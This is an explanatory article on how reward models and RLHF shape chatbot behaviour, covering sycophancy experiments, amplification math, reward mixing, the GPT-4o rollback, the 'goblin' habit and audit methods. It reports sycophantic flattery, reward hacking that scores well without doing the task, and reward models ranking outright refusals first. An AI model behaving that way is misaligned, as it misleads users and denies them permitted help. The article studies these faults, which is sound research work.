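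The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had judged them to be at fault. They read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed their actions, or one that disapproved. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on seven-point scales.

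| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. This may be because sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Participants still often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair.

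In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies labelled as human 0.64 points higher for quality, but the label had no significant effect on how far the replies changed their judgement.

The case that these effects are harmful is strongest for the imagined conflicts, where outside readers had agreed that the user was at fault. Some participants in the live chats may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions shortly after the advice, and compared approval with disapproval without including a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as support.

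The experiments did not train a reward model, but quality ratings like these are a common training signal. OpenAI admitted relying too heavily on short-term feedback when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, as The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* recounts.

### Ratings and well-being over several weeks

A single conversation may be too short to reveal a benefit. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal numbers to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each participant to one version.

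In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Labels from first conversations would therefore have overstated how engaging people found the relationship-seeking versions in the longer run. After a month, participants who had used those versions were more interested in AI companionship, but the researchers found no discernible difference in emotional or social health.

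However, participants did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful at any point in the month (estimated difference 0.2 points, 95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3). The weight on warmth may therefore depend on whether developers ask labellers which answer they like or which one helps them.

The results for conversation topic were similar. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss politics. Averaged over the month, participants rated the emotional conversations 2 points more likeable but 4 points less helpful. Those assigned to emotional conversations also had slightly worse emotional health at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations. Only the helpfulness ratings were in line with this small effect on well-being.

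Even ratings of usefulness can change with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial with 992 people, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary chatbots with ones that used personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbots seemed had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. Preference pairs rarely record how long a labeller has used a chatbot, so a reward model cannot adjust for it.

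People also act on a chatbot's advice without necessarily benefiting from it. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), people who had 20-minute conversations with a chatbot about health, careers or relationships reported following its advice, but had no discernible lasting improvement in well-being.

### When reward models disagree with users

Reward model scores do not always match users' approval. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared them for five ways of responding to a possibly harmful request: refusing outright, refusing with an explanation, redirecting the user to a safer topic, complying partially and complying fully. Partial compliance meant giving general information without usable detail or an open refusal.

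The researchers gave 480 participants either a harmless or a malicious reason for each request and had them rate the response. Participants liked full compliance best whatever the reason. They liked partial compliance next best, and it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as an outright refusal did.

Zheng and colleagues then scored the same kinds of response with five leading reward models and GPT-4o. The models often ranked partial compliance last. When the prompt included a malicious reason, most ranked outright or explained refusals higher, and several ranked outright refusal first. Their rankings also differed from one another. On a second set of requests that sounded harmful, two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of the reason.

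The researchers see the low scores for partial compliance as a fault in the reward models, but their experiment measured how people reacted to answers, not whether they benefited. Partial compliance is deliberately vague and gives the impression of cooperation. Someone with a legitimate question may like such an answer because they don't notice what is missing, whereas after an open refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere. Full compliance with a malicious request may please the user and harm someone else. A reward model whose scores differ from users' approval in these cases may be doing what its developers want.

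The low scores also contrast with the previous section's finding that reward models prefer vaguer answers to research questions, so the weight on vagueness probably depends on the kind of prompt.

### When approval tracks benefit

Approval often contains useful information about benefit. In the human shopping experiment, ratings given before the outcome correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on simulated hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate feedback. People judged reasonably well when the answers were mostly truthful, but not when training had shaped the answers to please them. Approval may therefore be a good guide to the benefit of the base policy's answers but a poor one after optimisation.

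Readers can also recognise some faults. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people rarely adopted a chatbot's moral advice when the chatbot gave bad reasons for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that labellers in HH-RLHF favoured agreement more strongly when the user's factual claim was valid.

Outcome measures can also miss things people value. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people who could choose a response style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Feeling understood may be a real benefit to someone who is lonely or upset. But after three weeks of such conversations, participants were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Deciding whether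 the comfort outweighed this loss of satisfaction requires a value judgement as well as data.

The same applies to the other measures. Willingness to apologise is a benefit only if an apology is due, and the utility score in the shopping task was based only on one requirement and the price. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which people may sometimes have good reason to do.

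Judging by outcomes also makes the labels noisier, because outcomes depend partly on luck. Suppose good advice works 80% of the time and poor advice 60% of the time, and a labeller sees one independent outcome of each. Only the good advice succeeds in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases, and only the poor advice in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. If the labeller picks the successful advice when only one succeeds and tosses a coin otherwise, the good advice wins 60% of comparisons and gets a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The weight still has the right sign, whereas judging by foresight in the television example reverses it.

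## How optimisation turns weights into behaviour

Users encounter a reward model's weights only through the policy that developers train on its scores. A behaviour with a large weight can stay rare after training, and one with no weight can become more common. The result also depends on what the base policy already does, the optimisation pressure and any other reward signals in use.

### How a score advantage changes a behaviour's frequency

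Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution given earlier, in which training reweights each answer's original probability in proportion to exp(β · r). For a single prompt, let g be 1 if an answer shows a behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The share of answers that show the behaviour then changes by

change = Cov(g, exp(β · r)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β · r). The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the behaviour tend to have larger values of exp(β · r). Both quantities describe the base policy's answers, so developers can estimate them before any training.

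The formula can also be written in terms of two groups of answers, those with the behaviour and those without it:

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that show the behaviour, m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. The behaviour becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small if the behaviour was very rare or nearly universal in the base policy.

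Suppose answers with the behaviour always score 1 point more than answers without it. Then m₁ is e^β times m₀, and training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e^β. At β = 1, a behaviour that starts in 20% of answers (odds of 0.25) rises to 40% (odds of 0.68).

| Share before training | After training at β = 1 | After training at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

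The score advantage is the same in every row, but at β = 1 the behaviour that started at 20% gains 20 percentage points and the one that started at 1% gains less than 2. The gain therefore depends on how often the policy already produces the behaviour, even though prevalence among the preference pairs doesn't affect the weight in a fully fitted linear model. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a base policy sticks to the facts whatever the user believes, optimisation has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

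A behaviour can also covary with the score merely because it accompanies a rewarded one. In the earlier example of accuracy and length, length had a weight of 0.2 but a raw association with the score of 0.8. If the base policy's answers to a prompt follow the same pattern, weak optimisation lengthens them by about 0.8β standard deviations. Even with a length weight of zero, they would still lengthen by about 0.6β, because favouring accurate answers also favours long ones. An increase in length therefore doesn't prove that the reward model gives length any weight.

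Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule:

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking counts. If every answer with the behaviour outscores every answer without it, the system returns one with the behaviour unless all N samples lack it. With N = 4, a behaviour that starts at 20% rises to 59%, and one that starts at 1% rises to 3.9%. With N = 16, they reach 97% and 15%. These figures would be the same for an advantage of 0.1 points or 10.

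### Rare answers with very high scores

When optimisation pressure is weak, whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on average scores. For example, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a mistaken user score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Under stronger pressure, the highest scores count for more, and Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the change can then reverse.

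Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.15, which is 0.85 less than corrections. If 20% of the base policy's answers agree, optimisation lowers that share to 15% at β = 1 but raises it to 42% at β = 2. The share rises because, at β = 2, exp(β · r) is about 403 for the few high-scoring agreeing answers and only 7.4 for corrections. The difference in average scores, though calculated correctly, would therefore wrongly suggest that agreement becomes less common at β = 2.

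### Which labels favour agreement

Optimisation amplifies a gap between scores that comes from the labels. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. They define labeller bias as the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), over mixed pairs, where P is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly and data are unlimited, this bias equals the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy whenever the bias is positive.

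A behaviour can win most mixed pairs and still have a negative bias, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce it. Once the optimisation strength β exceeds about 0.1, agreement rises above its starting level, because training has removed much of the crude flattery and continues to favour the tactful kind.

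Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the model's errors. For example, if all probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is wrong by 2 percentage points on average, a bias above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.22 is sufficient. That corresponds to labellers choosing agreement about 55% of the time.

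They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts, since these labellers may share the mistaken beliefs in those prompts. The preference data described earlier offer mixed support. People judged answers to their own prompts in both Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, but only the Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims.

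### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

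For most prompts, the three reward models gave correcting answers a higher average score than agreeing ones. Agreeing answers had the higher average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to the ordinary answers of a different policy. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others, as predicted. The design partly guarantees this result, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select the answers. But the result shows that a gap measured on specially written answers can predict how selection changes another policy's ordinary answers.

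The instructions to support the user may also have made answers sound warmer or more assertive. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap may reflect style rather than agreement.

### A penalty for agreement

If developers can't remove the bias from the labels, they can subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

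λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the example with a constant advantage of 1, λ is 1 at any pressure, which cancels the advantage. In the example with rare high-scoring answers, no penalty is needed at β = 1, because agreement falls anyway, but a penalty of 0.53 is needed at β = 2. The right correction therefore depends on both the reward model and how hard developers intend to optimise.

The penalised policy stays closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary training would have produced, of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the base policy already had. To apply the penalty, developers need to identify prompts that contain false beliefs and reliably detect agreement with those beliefs, even when an answer only hints at it. If the detector makes systematic errors, the policy may learn to exploit them. A single penalty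 for all such prompts would be more practical than a separate one for each.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a related approach, in which OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. GPT-5's main chat model had an average sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward signal.

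### Adding several reward signals together

Developers often score answers for several qualities. *DVAO* (2026), a method for training on multiple rewards, describes a weighted sum as the usual way to combine these scores. A behaviour's net weight is then the sum of its weights in the separate scores, each multiplied by that score's coefficient.

Suppose one signal gives flattery a weight of −1.0 and another gives it +0.6. The net weight depends on the mix:

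- 50:50 gives 0.5 × (−1.0) + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2
- 30:70 gives 0.3 × (−1.0) + 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.12

If 20% of the base policy's answers are flattering and β is 3, the first mix reduces flattery to 12% and the second raises it to 26%, even though the signals themselves are the same. The effect on flattery reverses when the first signal's share drops below 37.5%, so a developer who adjusts the mix for an unrelated reason could cause this without noticing.

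These shares describe the real balance only if the two signals' scores have a similar spread. If the second signal's scores were twice as large, its weight for flattery would be +1.2, and even the 50:50 mix would give flattery a combined weight of +0.1.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *MO-GRPO* for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with positive results more likely. If developers add up uncorrelated reward signals before these steps, each signal's correlation with the final result equals its standard deviation divided by the total's. For two signals with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard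 deviation is √26 ≈ 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy therefore learns almost entirely from the second signal, although both have the same nominal weight.

The researchers also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. In one case the trained model wrote a simple English sentence instead of Japanese, and it scored 0.99 for readability.

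When Ichihara and colleagues put each signal on a common scale before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time. This scaling gives uncorrelated signals equal influence, but developers still have to decide whether they want that. It can also magnify trivial differences. If all the answers in a group are almost equally safe, dividing by the tiny spread in their safety scores makes the safest one look much better than the rest.

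A signal with a small spread can still be harmful. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained policies on scores from judge models that had been given arbitrary preferences, such as for one animal over another. The part of the reward that differed between judges accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but it still passed the preference on to the policy. In both settings where the researchers removed that part, the transfer disappeared.

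### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta published an unusually detailed test of what happens when developers change the weights on different reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would give a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), using a separate set of prompts for each. They then varied the weight on hearts and tested the resulting chatbots with real users.

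| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbots learned to say goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing.

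The odds of a goodbye roughly quadrupled from the baseline to the highest weight. Because goodbyes were rare, their frequency rose by only about 2 percentage points. The same change in odds would raise a more common behaviour from 20% to 50%.

Length changed by at most 2%. Han and colleagues had checked before training that the heart model's scores had little correlation with length. The heart model also penalised some justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this penalty.

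### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, and their relative weighting shapes the final behaviour. The update discussed in the paper added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the ratings probably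 contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This resembles the move from a 50:50 mix to a 30:70 mix, in which a second signal outweighs the one that penalises flattery. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the results of retraining without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the public evidence doesn't show how much of the change came from those ratings.

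OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a test based on users' approval was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because users approved of it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

### Values that bring agreement with them

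A single reward can also give unintended weight to agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with language model judges that scored answers using written rubrics. They started with 3,602 values, such as empathy and courtesy, that earlier research had found in real conversations with AI, and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

A language model then wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics explicitly rewarded it. The rubric for social harmony, for instance, favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

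The researchers used GRPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric, and another copy on a neutral one. They then measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have challenged them.

| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasising the value (average of 20) | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasising the opposite (average of 20) | 36.93% |

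For all 20 values, the policy trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often than its counterpart. The gap was largest for supportiveness (6.0 percentage points), narrative integrity, which means accepting the user's account of events (4.7), and social harmony (4.0). The average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, and was still growing when training ended.

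Emphasising a value raised the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 9% on average compared with the neutral rubric. This effect was modest, considering how directly some rubrics rewarded agreement. In the two-group formula, it corresponds to a constant score advantage of 0.08 at β = 1. Longer training or a different model might produce a larger effect.

The 20 values were also chosen to bring out the problem. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly selected values, the gaps went in both directions. Emphasising self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The effect of rewarding a value on sycophancy therefore depends on whether the rubric defines that value in a way that rewards agreement or correction.

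### How a habit spread beyond its reward

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit that training rewards in one setting can appear in others. The formulas above don't capture this effect because they treat each prompt separately.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, the word was about 78 times as common with the Nerdy personality as without it.

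To find the cause of the creature words, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was supposed to measure playfulness. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin", although nobody had intended to reward those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Most of the mentions still came from Nerdy users because the starting rate without the instructions was much lower.

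Developers often fine-tune new models on answers from earlier ones, which probably spreads the behaviour further. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Each generation can then start with a higher rate than the last. In the example with a constant advantage of 1, a behaviour that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% after one round at β = 1. If each trained policy becomes the base policy for the next round, with the same reward, the share rises to 7% after the second round and 17% after the third. Three rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 3.

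OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and used the words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction.

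In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated when such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small language models to show one of four behaviours, including mentions of goblins, under one of 15 standing instructions. They then measured how much more common the behaviour was under the training instruction than under others. Before training, they had compared each model's internal activations under each instruction with those under its default settings. Habits tended to spread further when the two were similar. The correlation between distance from the default and how well the habit stayed confined to the training instruction was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

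Earlier training also affected how closely goblin mentions were tied to a special instruction. Mentions learned under the instruction were normally 63.5 percentage points more common under it than elsewhere, but the gap was only 4.8 points if the model had first learned to mention goblins under its default settings. These models learned from example answers, not from a reward, so the experiment is closer to OpenAI's reuse of old answers than to the original Nerdy training.

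Zhao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as a remedy in reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the model's behaviour under a chosen reference instruction close to what it was before. Here the unwanted habit was exploiting flaws in the reward to score well without doing the task properly. The penalty reduced this from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under every instruction tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

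## Methods for auditing a reward model's weights

The word "goblin" had already spread through ChatGPT's answers by the time OpenAI found that training was rewarding it. An audit measures a reward model's weights directly, ideally before developers use its scores to train a policy. Dataset audits, such as the one by Movva and colleagues, examine the labels, but a trained reward model's scores can differ from the labels it learned from, so auditors also need to test the model itself.

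| Method | What the auditor needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Scored answers, rated for each listed behaviour | A weight for each listed behaviour |
| Counterfactual pairs | A rewriting model and the ability to score new text | The average effect of changing one behaviour |
| Open-ended discovery | The same, plus pairs of scored answers | Written descriptions of behaviours that raise the score |
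| Sparse autoencoders | The reward model's internal numbers | Internal features that affect the score |
| Susceptibilities | The reward model's parameters and training data | The training pairs behind a result |
| Reward inference | A policy's answers before and after training | A range of rewards that could explain the change |

### Regression on labelled behaviours

Regression takes the least work of these methods because it needs only scores and ratings for existing answers. If the list contains a single yes-or-no behaviour, its weight is the average score of answers that show it minus the average score of answers that don't.

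Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tested how misleading that simple comparison can be. They used a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive in place of a reward model, because its scores should depend little on length. They then assembled sets of 9,374 reviews with increasingly strong correlations between length and positivity. The measured effect of length grew with this correlation, although the classifier stayed the same.

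Adding sentiment to the regression would correct this error, but in a real audit, the auditors may not think of the missing behaviour. Regression therefore works best as a first screen.

### Rewriting an answer twice

With counterfactual pairs, an auditor doesn't have to list every other behaviour, but a language model that rewrites an answer to change one behaviour usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else.

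Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. They scored the reviews with FsfairX, an open reward model whose scores should not depend on the first letter. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant. This comparison suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points, even though the rewrite also removed the typos.

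Their method, RATE, rewrites the rewritten version as well, this time to restore the original behaviour. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The measured effect of the vowel is then −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For an answer that has the behaviour, the calculation is

effect = score of the second rewrite (behaviour restored) − score of the first rewrite (behaviour removed)

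If an answer lacks the behaviour, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it again. The auditor then subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Suppose the behaviour is worth τ points and the incidental corrections made in rewriting are worth e. Comparing an original that has the behaviour with a rewrite that lacks it gives τ − e, while comparing the two rewrites gives (τ + e) − e = τ.

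The incidental changes cancel only if they are the same, on average, in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the behaviour. Rewriting for length probably violates the first condition, because a model asked to lengthen an answer tends to add information, and one asked to shorten it tends to remove some. RATE's estimate of the effect of length would then include the value of that information.

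Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to leading reward models, measuring effects in standard deviations. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may sometimes be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. One reward model, built to correct several biases in FsfairX, reduced the effect of length by less than the simple comparison indicated, and it may have begun to penalise complexity. Length bias is not always an artefact, however, because the edited pairs described earlier revealed a preference for length that people did not share.

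The method is inexpensive, as rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60. The auditor can also separately report the effect of removing a behaviour from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that don't. These two effects can differ substantially.

There is no objective test of whether a rewrite is good enough, so someone has to read a sample. Rewording alone can also change scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrases with the same meaning can reverse which answer a reward model prefers. An audit should therefore include neutral rewrites, which change the wording but not the behaviour, to measure this effect.

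### Finding behaviours nobody listed

An auditor who tests only for biases they already suspect will miss unexpected ones, such as a preference for goblins. Christian and colleagues needed no list of suspected biases because they scored every possible one-word answer, but this method reveals little about full answers. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to explain in ordinary words why a reward model scored one answer above another.

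This explainer receives a prompt and two answers, and it describes behaviours that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring one. A second language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model scores the edited answers, and a description passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues then train the explainer with DPO, using passing and failing descriptions as preference pairs.

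The study tested explainers built on three language models with three reward models. Depending on the combination, 38–48% of the descriptions passed in both directions on new pairs. The rate was 35–38% for GPT-4o, which was prompted to write descriptions without this training, and 19–23% for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. So the training helps, but more than half of the descriptions still fail in at least one direction.

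Passing the test also doesn't show that the proposed behaviour caused the change in score. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the proposed behaviour is answering the question directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that answer had muddled the facts, so the new sentence made it both more direct and more accurate. Each edit is also a single rewrite, which leaves it open to the errors that RATE tries to cancel.

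The researchers derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included padding, repeating the user's own details, more assertive wording and adding precise statements of uncertainty. They then tried to repair three reward models by adding a suspected bias to the rejected answers and training further on the altered data, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial cues.

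| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of each improvement. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, a second test of bias, where FsfairX rose from 62.6% to 70.4% with them and to 65.1% with ordinary data. General judging ability changed by less than 2 percentage points in either direction.

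The method finds behaviours that affect the score, but someone still has to work out whether they should affect it. A language model helped decide which of these behaviours were biases, and those decisions can be wrong. For example, a statement of uncertainty may be a trick to sound credible, or it may be what the user needs.

### Features inside the reward model

An auditor can edit a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of editing the text itself. A sparse autoencoder can express these activations as features, some of which correspond to recognisable properties such as bold type. Switching a feature off and scoring the answer again shows how much that feature contributed to the score.

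An early example is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a forum post about a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on part of HH-RLHF. The project trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers. It used a fast approximation to find the 300 features that seemed to affect the score most, then switched these off one at a time to measure their actual effect.

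Several of the features were crude. One responded to "I don't know", and switching it off raised the score of a human-preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others penalised web addresses. Adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong could greatly raise the score of an answer to a simple factual question.

A reader of the post checked the training labels. Among pairs in which only one answer contained "I don't know", people preferred that answer in 165 and rejected it in 230, a win rate of 42%, which is equivalent to a raw weight of ln(165/230) ≈ −0.33. For web addresses, the counts were 199 and 940, which gives −1.55. The labels therefore explain why the reward model penalised both, though in many pairs people preferred the answer that contained the phrase or the address.

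The post states that the features left part of the score differences unexplained, but it gives no percentage. For example, switching off the three features for conceding to the user lowered the score, but it stayed higher than it was without the concession. The analysis also covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, so it probably missed features that matter when scores are closer.

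In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to repair reward models without retraining them. They generated 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. They used publicly available autoencoders to find features that were consistently more active in the formatted versions, and selected the top ten. Whenever the reward model scored an answer, they set those ten features to zero and passed the reconstructed activations to the next layer.

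They measured the effect on RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The right answer has the more elaborate style on easy items, the wrong answer has it on hard items, and the styles match on normal items. Averaged over six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on hard items and fell by 5.1 on easy ones and 1.0 on normal ones. Some loss on easy items is expected, because the models had been able to use formatting to pick the right answer.

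A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three kinds of item, so the gap between easy and hard items roughly measures how much a model relies on style. The repair reduced the average gap from 42 points to about 30, so the ten features account for less than a third of it. Part of the remainder must come from other sources, since the more elaborate answers in RM-Bench are also longer and Sun and colleagues targeted only formatting.

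The autoencoder, which was trained on the original language model rather than the reward model, reconstructs the reward model's activations imperfectly. In the first ten layers, reconstructing them without removing any feature changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The reconstruction failed in later layers, so Sun and colleagues could not search for features there. A behaviour that depends on meaning, such as unjustified agreement, may well be represented mainly in those layers.

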